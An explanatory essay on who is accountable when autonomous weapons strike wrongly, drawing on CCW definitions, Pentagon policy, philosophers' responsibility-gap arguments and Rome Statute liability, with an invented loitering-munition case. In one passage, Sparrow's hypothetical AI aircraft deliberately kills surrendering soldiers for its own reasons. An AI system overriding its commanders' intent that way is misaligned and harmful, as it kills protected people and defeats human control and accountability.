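# Accountability for decisions made with autonomous weapons: how it is agreed, how it is tested, and how it varies by system and situation

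## What autonomous weapons are and what accountability for them means

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention in those tasks. An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against one target. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. During an engagement, it searches, tracks, fires and checks for a hit without operator input, according to Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Sari notes that such weapons have so far mostly fired at missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians, but expects machine learning to widen the range of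 both targets and places.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It is usually clear whose decision needs explaining when a rifle is fired, but many people make decisions that lead to an autonomous weapon's strike, and possibly none of them decided to hit the particular thing it hit.

### Where the definition draws its line

States have argued for years over how to define autonomous weapons, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) provisionally agreed on one wording in its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. That wording covers any "functionally integrated" set of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening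 "in the execution of these tasks".

The closing phrase matters because people intervene in nearly everything else, and someone always tells the weapon what to look for. The Group therefore added that a system can still meet the definition when a person sets the parameters of the target. Without that addition almost nothing would qualify, since, as Sari observes, the usual assumption is that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets. They match sensor data against a profile that people wrote beforehand. The Group also included systems that operators use only to damage objects, such as equipment.

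A real example is the Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, which Sari describes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. People have already decided that hostile radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set how close a match must be, but the weapon finds the individual radar.

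A system falls outside the definition when people choose the individual targets. The Group's chair explained the boundary in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. If the personnel planning an attack have themselves picked out a particular group, such as the tanks in one column, they have chosen the targets. If they have named only a category, such as tanks, and the system determines which members of it to attack, the system stays within the definition.

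That same month the Group reworded the definition, replacing "functionally integrated" with "operating together" and "can" with "capable of". Sari examined the change in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The older phrase excluded equipment that a weapon could do without, such as a weather station that feeds data to a missile battery. On a literal reading, the new wording might include any networked sensor capable of helping to find a target. If so, more people might have to answer for a strike as the network grows. Neither wording is law, and the CCW's review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

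A targeting support system, unlike an autonomous weapon, proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. The simplest form, described in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), is a camera program that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot act on them. The American Project Maven detects and labels objects in video and satellite images for analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. Sari describes the difference in terms of layers, with at least one human decision always coming between such software and any use of force. But Sari grants that some tools may leave the operator with little to do but confirm, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

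### Why the Pentagon's definitions are in dispute

Under the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, a weapon system counts as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from an operator. The directive defines a semi-autonomous system as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The verb "select" is part of the problem. Sari asks whether it includes the operator's choice of a category of target or only the weapon's discovery of a member of that category, and finds no authoritative answer. Another problem is that one definition uses "can" and the other "intended". A munition that can search for and attack targets on its own, but that its makers intend only for targets an operator has already picked, seems to fit both.

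In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work on these questions at the Pentagon, write that people use the same few terms for anything from a cruise missile flying without GPS to a machine that selects human targets on its own. They attribute part of the 2026 break between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic to this confusion, because the company's chief executive spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" while the department used "autonomous weapon systems" to mean something different. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says that American policy does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each engagement, although many people believe it does. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update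 the existing wording rather than replace it.

Horowitz and Kahn would prefer to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous, and this is probably the better question for accountability. A yes or no answer settles which rules apply, but an investigator cannot learn from it which decisions people kept for themselves.

### Five things that "responsible" can mean

An assigned responsibility is a duty that a named person or office receives before anyone uses the weapon. For example, an army might name a colonel who must approve every change to the list of objects that a drone may attack. One stated purpose of Directive 3000.09, in the copy annotated by Scharre (2023), is to assign responsibilities for the development and use of autonomous functions.

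The colonel is accountable for an approval only if somebody, such as a board of inquiry, can later summon the colonel, demand reasons and end the colonel's career over a bad answer. Putting the colonel's name on a form is not enough without a board that has these powers.

Moral blame is a judgement on how the colonel acted, and it doesn't require a board. If the colonel signed without reading the test results, blame is fair even if the drone never hits anything it shouldn't. If the colonel checked everything carefully but a supplier deceived them with false data, they still owe the board an explanation but may deserve no blame.

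Individual liability means the law can punish a person for a harm or make them pay for it. If the colonel deliberately adds ambulances to the list, a court could convict the colonel of a war crime. State responsibility is separate, so the colonel's country may owe reparation for a destroyed ambulance whether or not a court convicts the colonel.

Arguments about autonomous weapons often confuse these senses of accountability. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) treated legal accountability and moral responsibility as separate reasons for wanting people in control. They also described the worry behind the debate, the responsibility gap, in which a weapon causes wrongful harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. There can be a gap in one sense of accountability but not in another. For example, a state can pay compensation for a death for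 which nobody is to blame. The CCW negotiators wrote that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines", but this does not settle which people should be accountable, or for what.

### The human decisions, in order

People make decisions about an autonomous weapon from years before a strike until long after it. In rough order they are:

1. Requirement. A defence ministry decides what it wants the weapon to attack, and in what surroundings.
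2. Design. Engineers choose the sensors, build the target profile and fix how confident a match must be before the weapon attacks.
3. Testing. Evaluators choose the conditions of the trials and decide how many errors are too many.
4. Approval. Officials decide whether to adopt the weapon. This stage includes the legal weapon review, a state's check on whether the weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.
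5. Mission planning. A commander and staff choose the place and time and set the operating limits, which are bounds on the weapon's area, duration, target types and number of engagements.
6. Activation. Someone launches the weapon or switches it on.
7. Supervision. An operator watches and, if the weapon allows it, calls off an attack.
8. Investigation. After a suspected error, investigators work out what happened and their superiors decide what to do about it.

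The order can vary. A weapon already in the field goes back to design when its software is updated. Under the GGE on LAWS text, states should review a system again after any change that significantly affects how it identifies, selects or engages targets.

In the NATO mission planning procedure that Sari describes, staff find candidate targets, check the intelligence behind them, confirm that each is a lawful objective and rank them. Just before the attack, someone must confirm that the object in the sights is the one on the list. When a person has named only a category of target, the list contains no individual vehicle to compare, and the weapon has to recognize a particular object as a target.

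The last human decision is the latest point at which a person could still have changed or stopped an engagement. It comes during supervision if an operator has a working link and enough time, and at activation if nobody can call the munition back. The negotiators allowed for both by writing that states should make sure that people can deactivate a system in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself, so supervision is optional.

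### What it means to test accountability

Testing accountability can mean testing the weapon itself. Engineers expose it to decoys, civilian vehicles and bad weather, and count its mistakes. The results matter for accountability because a commander who was never told the error rate can explain little about a mistake except that they trusted the weapon.

Testing can also mean questioning the people involved and checking their records. An inspector picks a past flight, or stages one, and asks the unit who approved the target profile, who set the time limit and what the sensor recorded at the moment of the match. This checks for traceability, the ability to reconstruct what the weapon sensed and did, and who decided what. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants traceability in any future treaty. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists traceability,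 predictability and reliability among the requirements that states must not drop.

It can also refer to investigation after real harm, which no exercise fully reproduces, because there are victims, evidence may be lying in a crater, and the people who hold the records may have reasons to protect themselves.

Success in one of these is weak evidence of success in the others. A unit might keep no record of who loaded the profile on a munition that makes one error in a thousand on the range, or keep thorough records of a weapon that nobody ever tested in fog. The December 2025 text also sets obligations of different strengths. States "should" test the weapon and train its users, but they "must" have effective means of investigating incidents that may involve violations of the law. Those means are internal, so each state would be investigating its own conduct.

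### Three duties in attack

Investigators judge a strike by international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, including who and what may be attacked. Three of its duties come up whenever a weapon hits the wrong target.

Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object's status can change. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The status of a tank or a military radar is much less likely to change.

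The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Whether attackers broke the rule depends on what they could foresee, so a terrible outcome does not by itself prove that they did.

Precautions in attack are the steps that planners and commanders must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods with civilians in mind, and, where several targets would serve equally well, attack the one that endangers civilians least. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that this object is the one about to be struck. Sari notes in the Lieber Institute essay that someone can know rocket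 launchers are lawful targets and still not know whether the vehicle in view is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

An autonomous weapon makes that fourth task harder. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that users must satisfy themselves at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, which is why the ICRC wants tight operating limits. Sari replies that there is no particular object to verify at activation, so the machine has to carry out part of the duty after launch. This seems accurate as a description of what happens, but it doesn't settle whether a machine's match is good enough to count as verification. Sari also sets a demanding condition, that people may delegate the task only if they can anticipate how the system will perform it and can account afterwards for how it did.

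### An invented case

An army is at war with a neighbour whose truck-mounted radars guide anti-aircraft missiles. A commander orders a search for the radar vehicles. The unit has a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. A planner limits the munition to a 40-minute search of 25 square kilometres, with only radar vehicles as targets and only one engagement allowed. An operator activates the munition. Nobody in the unit has chosen a specific vehicle for it to attack.

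Within the area and before the 40 minutes are up, the munition matches a vehicle to its stored profile for radar vehicles, dives and destroys it. The vehicle is a civilian truck, and the strike kills its driver.

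## Philosophical arguments on whether responsibility can be accepted in advance

In the invented case, the commander could have signed a statement before the munition was launched, accepting responsibility for whatever it hit. Philosophers disagree about what this would achieve. Some think that a weapon that finds its own targets can kill wrongfully without anyone deserving blame, and that signing a statement does not change this. Others think the commander would be responsible even without signing, and still others think that signing is what would make the commander responsible.

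### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its name. It discusses lifts, toy robots and cancer-screening software, and mentions missiles only in passing. Its premise is that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts, be free to decide, and have alternatives to choose from. The manual for an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the user by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

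Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses both to choose a route. The rover falls into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover was misled by its experience on Mars. When a machine learns by trial and error while in use, its makers have to permit errors, since that is how it improves. Matthias thought that society would not give up such machines and would therefore face more and more cases in which nobody had enough control to be responsible.

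Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an aircraft, run by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Combined with the point about control, Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
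2. Others can justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it.
3. The designers and programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon do not control which targets it chooses.
4. The commander who sends it into battle does not control this either.
5. Nobody can hold the weapon responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. So when such a weapon chooses to kill wrongfully, there is nobody to hold responsible.
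7. So it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

Sparrow's premise that someone must accept responsibility for killing in war rests on respect for the dead. He thinks that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The premise also has a practical basis, since nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the criminals. Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons that make this normal, including anti-personnel mines.

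He excuses the programmers on two grounds. If they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyer took on that risk by using it. And if the weapon learns from experience, the programmers can no more be held responsible for its choices than parents can for those of their grown children.

The commander is a harder case because officers already answer for weapons that go astray. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss, and remains responsible when they do. Sparrow agrees that this comparison holds for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He argues that it fails if the weapon really chooses, because its orders then influence its actions but don't determine them. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear the guilt themselves.

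Sparrow argues that docking a machine's wages, locking it up or destroying it would count as punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that would leave people remorseful if it turned out to be innocent. A machine capable of that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put a moral person at risk.

Holding something responsible may not require it to suffer. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that courts can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, even though nobody thinks the ship suffers. They suggest similar treatment for AI agents whose owners are dead or impossible to find. This would do little for the truck driver's family, because the munition has blown itself up, it had no money, and everyone knows which army owned it.

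Less of the argument applies to the invented case than its reputation suggests. The munition compares what it senses with a profile that people wrote, and it has no goals of its own. Sparrow concedes that existing autonomous weapons are analogous to other long-range weapons, so on his view the commander is probably responsible for the driver much as for someone killed by a stray shell. He doesn't say at what point the comparison stops holding. His list of weapons then in development includes a similar munition, an American one meant to search 33 square miles for missile launchers and armour.

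Matthias's version applies more broadly because it depends on whether people can predict the machine. If the munition recognizes radars with a neural network, its engineers cannot directly read what the network has learned and can only test it on examples. But if the network stopped learning before launch, they still had far more control than the rover's makers, because they could have tested it beforehand on, say, ten thousand civilian trucks.

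### Does the commander really lack control?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison with child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in central Africa, armed them and led them into massacres. Kony and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for those killings. Giving a dangerous tool to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, and the person who does so is responsible for the result, just as an adult would be for handing car keys to a learner and walking away.

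This seems right for adults who know that the child, or the machine, is not up to the task. It applies less clearly to a commander who had good reason to think the munition was up to it. In the invented case, the charge of negligence depends on what the commander knew about the munition's mistakes and on whether the search area contained civilian trucks that looked like radar vehicles.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by pointing to the military chain of command, which already settles who is responsible for what. On this view, the commander is responsible for ordering the search, the planner for setting the limits, and the operator for activating the munition properly. But the hard version of the case is the one where everyone did their part well, and dividing up the duties doesn't rule that out.

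Himmelreich (2019) disputes the premise that commanders lack control. On this account, a commander controls an outcome if it would follow from the commander's order in all relevantly similar situations and would not occur without that order. The commander must also have had a real choice, including an option that avoided the risk. The test does not depend on how the weapon reaches its decision. To support it, Himmelreich describes a killer whose act kills one of two people at random. The killer cannot control which of them dies, and may even have hoped to kill the other, but is still responsible.

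Without the commander's order, the truck driver would be alive. The other half of the test is harder to meet. If the commander sent out the munition a hundred times in similar conditions, it might hit a radar vehicle or find nothing on ninety-nine of them. Unlike the random killer, the commander was not certain to kill an innocent person. The commander reliably controlled only whether people in those 25 square kilometres faced a risk. It is fair to hold the commander responsible for imposing that risk, but holding the commander responsible for the death requires the further principle that whoever knowingly imposes a risk is responsible for the harm if it occurs. Many people accept that principle. Himmelreich also sets aside what the commander knew. Knowledge is a separate condition for moral responsibility, so a commander who had control might still have an excuse.

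### Signing for whatever happens

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept nearly all of Sparrow's argument, including that neither the programmers nor the machine can bear the blame and that it would be unfair to blame a commander afterwards. They propose that someone of high standing, such as a president or a general, accept responsibility beforehand for everything the weapons do, even if that person has no causal link to a particular killing. They call this "blank check" responsibility.

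The signatory must understand that the weapons can make their own decisions, and must consent freely. If someone is forced to sign, whoever forced them becomes responsible instead. Lower-ranking soldiers may formally record that they are unwilling to share the responsibility. In exchange for accepting it, the signatory gets the prestige of the office and praise when the weapons do something admirable. Champagne and Tonkens expect this arrangement to make leaders careful, because a leader who isn't confident in the weapons can decline to sign, and nobody should deploy them unless someone signs. They model the signatory on a ship's captain, who takes the blame for her officers' actions as part of the job.

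They anticipate the objection that people are morally responsible only for acts they had some part in. They reply that people can agree to link a person to an act, much as they agree that the word "chair" stands for chairs.

Some kinds of responsibility can plausibly be accepted in advance. Somebody who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend can't, despite never having spent the money. In the same way, a general who signs for the munition can take on a duty to appear before a board of inquiry, explain the decision to use it, apologise to the driver's family and resign. The general owes these things because of the promise, so the munition's unexpected behaviour would be a poor excuse.

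Blame works differently, because it is a judgement on how someone acted. Suppose the army paid a retired general, who knew nothing about the operation, to sign for every strike that month. If consent were enough to create blame, the general would be to blame for the driver's death, which is hard to believe. Similarly, a volunteer can't take over the guilt for someone else's murder, however sincere the offer. The general could be to blame for signing carelessly, but that would be blame for recklessness, which doesn't depend on the blank cheque. Champagne and Tonkens claim more than this when they say that consent justifies punishing the signatory. The example of the ship's captain doesn't really support their claim, because captains train and supervise their crews and so are often at fault themselves when a crew behaves badly. When they are not at fault, what remains looks like a duty to answer.

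The consent may also be less than free, because under Champagne and Tonkens's proposal an officer who objects to accepting responsibility has to give up the post.

Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, proposes a similar arrangement that does not rely on consent. Reed argues that people should sometimes be accountable for acts they did not commit. The duty to answer for those acts might fall to someone whom others can deem culpable, or to an organisation that bears collective guilt. In the invented case, that could be the army or the defence ministry, even if no officer made a mistake. Reed admits that states are unlikely to create an international body with the power to impose this duty.

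Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard treat acceptance as a gamble. In their view, responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does is meaningful only if others assign it fairly and the person accepts it as a judgement on their own moral character. Because nobody can fully predict these weapons, only someone willing to bet on the outcome can accept responsibility in this sense. They think this bet is permissible with non-lethal weapons but not with lethal ones. So they would hold the commander responsible for gambling with lives at all, even if the munition had found a radar vehicle with its crew inside. This explains better than the blank cheque why the signatory might deserve blame, since it points to something the signatory did. But Taddeo and Blanchard then have to explain why the bet is worse than ordering artillery fire, which can also kill people whom nobody meant to kill. The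 difference probably has to be the size of the uncertainty, which varies greatly from one weapon to another.

Even if a signature creates only a duty to answer, there are practical reasons to want one. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US Defense Department institute, warns that leaders may use confidence scores and approval procedures as "moral insulation", so that violence feels technically authorised and nobody feels responsible for it. The chapter treats a commander's responsibility as inalienable, which would mean that the commander in the invented case owes an answer with or without a signature. Longo's *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, describes how blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system when an organisation hasn't made roles explicit. If no general had signed, that would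 be the operator who activated the munition.

### A tolerable rate of error

In their second argument, Simpson and Müller give up the idea that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. They start with the example of a bridge. Regulators decide how robust it has to be, for example that it should carry vehicles of up to five tonnes for a hundred years. Engineers have to build it to that standard, and drivers have to respect the weight limit. If the bridge collapses under a seven-tonne truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineers put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible, and probably the inspector is too. But if it collapses after the kind of heavy rain that comes once in three hundred years, everyone may have done what they should have. Making the bridge strong enough for such rain would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

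Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. For a weapon, this would include how often it may attack civilians by mistake. Public authorities would have to set the level and license only weapons that meet it, engineers would have to build to it, and commanders would have to use the weapons only in the conditions for which the level was set. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone does their part and the level permits, say, one civilian attacked for every hundred combatants, nobody is to blame for that civilian's death. Simpson and Müller acknowledge this "blameworthiness gap". They think an army could still owe the victims compensation, just as a drug company may owe it to a patient who suffers a rare side effect, even though the company was right to sell the drug.

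Civilians might ask why they should accept the risk from autonomous weapons, since they didn't agree to it and the attacking army gains most by having fewer of its own soldiers in danger. Simpson and Müller illustrate the problem with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. A government could cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them while raising it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Only about 11 people would then die, but a million people would face five times their original risk for the benefit of everyone else, which seems unfair. If the government instead removed the risk entirely for half the population and cut it to 1 in a million for the other half, about 10 people would die. The benefit would be unequal, but everyone would be safer than before.

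Autonomous weapons are acceptable in this respect, according to Simpson and Müller, only if they resemble the policy that makes everyone safer. The attacking soldiers are the people whose risk disappears, and the enemy's civilians are the people whose risk must at least fall. This gives two conditions:

- Civilians must face less risk of wrongful death from a force with autonomous weapons than from an entirely human force.
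- The risk must also be as low as is technologically feasible.

The comparison covers the operations of a whole force, which is easy to forget when people quote error rates. Suppose that human crews would make 100 attacks in an area and hit two civilian vehicles. If a munition makes half as many mistakes per attack, but is so cheap and safe to use that the army makes 300 attacks with it, it will hit three. Civilians are then worse off even though the weapon is more accurate, so the army has broken the condition on civilian risk.

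Matthias had already dismissed statistics in a footnote, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run well doesn't rule out an error or establish who is responsible for one. That is true, but Simpson and Müller use the rate for a different purpose, to judge whether people acted well beforehand. Their position is also closer to Sparrow's than it may seem, because he too accepts that some deaths in war are accidents that are nobody's fault. They still disagree about whether such deaths are accidents when a weapon, by design, causes them at a known rate.

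On this view, an investigator of the truck driver's death should blame the commander if the munition was sent out in weather that its specification excluded, the engineers if it mistook trucks for radars more often than the standard allowed, and the government if it never set a standard. If none of this happened, the state may owe the family compensation, but nobody did wrong. Investigators cannot tell which of these is true from one death, just as they could not tell that a drug is unsafe from one patient's hallucination. They need a record of many uses to estimate how often the munition mistakes trucks for radars. That rate is hard to measure, partly because radar vehicles and civilian vehicles can both be trucks. Simpson and Müller used the easier example of telling armoured vehicles from soft-skinned ones, though they thought it feasible to recognize a pick-up with a heavy machine gun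 on the back.

### Tracking and tracing

All these replies treat the weapon as fixed and address who should answer for it. Himmelreich's account is meant to rival that of Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who instead ask what a weapon and the organisation around it must be like for people to be responsible at all. They offer two conditions for meaningful human control.

Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. The commander in the invented case wanted to destroy radars and spare civilians. A munition that recognizes radar vehicles by features that distinguish them from other trucks tracks those reasons, even if it sometimes makes a mistake. One that reacts to any truck with a tall metal frame on the back does not, even if it happens to hit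 only radars that day. This condition is more demanding than Himmelreich's test, which does not require the weapon to respond to the content of the order.

Their tracing condition requires that one can trace the outcome back to at least one person, among those who designed or used the system, who understood what it could do and that they would be morally responsible for it. Traceability, by contrast, is about records. An army could have a perfect log of the flight and still fail to find such a person. Suppose the engineer knew that the munition confused radar vehicles with crane trucks, but didn't know where the army would use it. The commander knew that builders worked in the area, but had never heard that the munition made this mistake. Each had half of the knowledge needed to foresee the driver's death.

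In that situation, the two conditions would show that the weapon was not under meaningful human control, but they would not make the commander or the engineer guilty. The complaint would be against whoever fielded the weapon without combining the engineer's knowledge with the commander's. A signed acceptance could help if the army let people sign only after they had learned both things. The signature would then be evidence of understanding, which is worth more than consent alone. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, also traces the gap to limits on what people can know about opaque systems. Chateigner thinks no single safeguard is enough, and combines named accountability roles with hostile audits that use tests the developers have not seen.

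Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, treats moral responsibility as something people can hold collectively. Miller would prohibit weapons that operate with no human in or on the loop, but might allow some that a person watches and can stop. On this view, if nobody could have called the munition back, the people who chose to field it should not have done so. If the operator could have called it back, fielding it might be permissible under strict conditions, and judging the case would also require knowing what the operator was watching.

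### Several gaps rather than one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that people use the term "responsibility gap" for at least four problems. The culpability gap, the one Matthias described, arises when there is nobody whom others can legitimately blame. A moral accountability gap arises when the people involved cannot understand or explain what they did with the system's help, and a public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public institution. The active responsibility gap arises earlier, when people who build or use a system are unaware of their duties regarding what it does, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them.

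Signing in advance affects some of these gaps more than others. In the invented case it could narrow the public accountability gap, since the family and the parliament would know which general to summon. It might also narrow the active responsibility gap, because a general who expects a summons has a reason to ask about crane trucks before launch. It wouldn't help the general explain why the munition matched this particular truck if the engineers can't explain it either. For the reasons above, it also cannot close the culpability gap. If everyone took proper care, the general would be answering for a death that was nobody's fault. Whether that would satisfy the public is a separate question, and so is criminal liability, which usually depends on intent or knowledge.

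Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objects in the essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026) that efforts to make military AI "responsible" mostly amount to making it comply with international humanitarian law and other legal requirements, although many lawful acts are unethical. The word "responsibility" comes from the Latin for pledging something in return, and Schwarz takes it to describe a relation between people in which those who use force regard everyone it affects as human beings, not data points. In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), Schwarz had already argued that ethics was disappearing from warfare as AI became part of warfare's basic infrastructure. In the 2026 essay, Schwarz wants people to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future.

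That question would not help a board of inquiry choose between the commander, the planner and the engineers, and the family may want the board to make exactly that choice. But it brings in people whom the other views mostly leave out, such as the officials who decided years earlier that the army should have a weapon cheap enough to send out whenever it suspects there is a radar. Simpson and Müller concede part of the point, since their list of unanswered objections includes the concern that such weapons may make it too easy to go to war. An army could meet their standard for every munition it launches, with a general's signature on each one, and still be fighting a war that it would not have started without these weapons.

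## Who is liable under existing law

Signing for the munition in advance does not make a general guilty of a war crime, because a prosecutor has to prove what the general did and what they intended or knew. Other parts of the law are less demanding. For example, an army can demote an officer for carelessness that falls short of a crime.

Lawyers disagree about how much harm these rules leave uncovered. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, argued in 2013 that the people who deploy an autonomous weapon remain liable. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a clinic at Harvard Law School, concluded that operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would usually escape liability, and called for a ban. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International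 Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that the existing rules apply, but that states and scholars still dispute what several of them require.

### The war crime of attacking civilians

The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). To convict someone under it of attacking civilians in a war between states, a prosecutor has to prove five elements, which appear in an online legal digest, Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(i) Attacking civilians*:

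1. The conduct took place in an international armed conflict and was associated with it.
2. The accused knew the facts that made it an armed conflict.
3. The accused directed an attack.
4. The object of the attack was a civilian population, or individual civilians taking no direct part in the fighting.
5. The accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack.

In the invented case, the first three elements should be easy to prove. The fourth is less clear, because the commander sent the munition to find radar vehicles and it struck a truck. The object of the attack was arguably the radars if the attack began at launch, but it was the truck if the attack was the final dive. Bo and colleagues point out that Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks, defines an attack without specifying when one begins and ends. The fifth element is harder to prove,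 because the commander wanted to spare civilians.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, quoted in *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016), sets the general rule on the accused's state of mind and requires both intent and knowledge. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it, and they intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In Katanga, a case about a civil war, an ICC trial chamber held that the intent to attack civilians merely repeats Article 30's requirement that the accused meant to engage in the conduct. According to Case Matrix Network, the judges added that a court may infer this intent, so a prosecutor does not need a confession.

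The word "will" in Article 30 sets a high standard. Suppose a commander knows that the munition hits a civilian truck in one search out of fifty. The commander can still reasonably expect any particular search to end without a civilian death. But if the army makes 200 such searches, the chance of at least one wrong hit is about 98 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. Article 30 doesn't specify whether judges should consider one launch or the whole campaign. If they consider one launch, which would be natural in a trial about one death, a commander could be almost certain of killing a civilian eventually and still lack the required knowledge about any single strike.

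The commander's order helped cause the driver's death, but that isn't enough to make the commander criminally responsible. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that causation is a question of fact, while criminal responsibility also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness.

### Is recklessness enough?

A person acts recklessly when they know that an act may cause a forbidden result and take the risk without justification. Whether a reckless attack on civilians is a war crime depends on which treaty the court applies.

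Under Additional Protocol I, the accused must have acted "wilfully". In its commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC interprets this to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view. The Protocol also requires that the attack killed or injured someone. The Rome Statute does not, but it uses the word "intentionally", and its Article 30 does not mention recklessness. Bo and colleagues report that many scholars therefore think the Statute excludes recklessness. Others argue that it may cover *dolus eventualis*, a related idea from European legal systems in which someone foresees a likely harm and accepts it or is indifferent to it.

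Crootof treats Article 30 as another version of the wilfulness standard, and so discusses intentional and reckless users together. On this account, someone who recklessly deployed a weapon in a city when it couldn't distinguish lawful from unlawful targets would be guilty of a war crime. If Article 30 excludes recklessness, as some scholars argue, the ICC might acquit that person. A national court might still convict, because states can adopt a broader definition in their own criminal law.

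Lawyers also disagree about how much a user has to know. Some think that anyone using such a complex weapon needs to understand how it works internally, while others think it is enough to know its likely effects in a particular attack. Bo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect everyone to know everything, and would let users assume that the engineers and testers before them acted in good faith. They add that if legal weapon reviewers approve a munition only for open country, and the manual repeats this restriction, a commander who sends it into a town will find it hard to claim ignorance of it.

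Carelessness in checking a target is not itself a war crime under either treaty. A prosecutor can use it as evidence that the commander meant to hit civilians, but the commander may have an innocent explanation. Autonomy can also help people hide their intentions. A commander who wanted to destroy civilian trucks could send the munition to a busy road, set a loose standard for a target match, and claim to be hunting radars.

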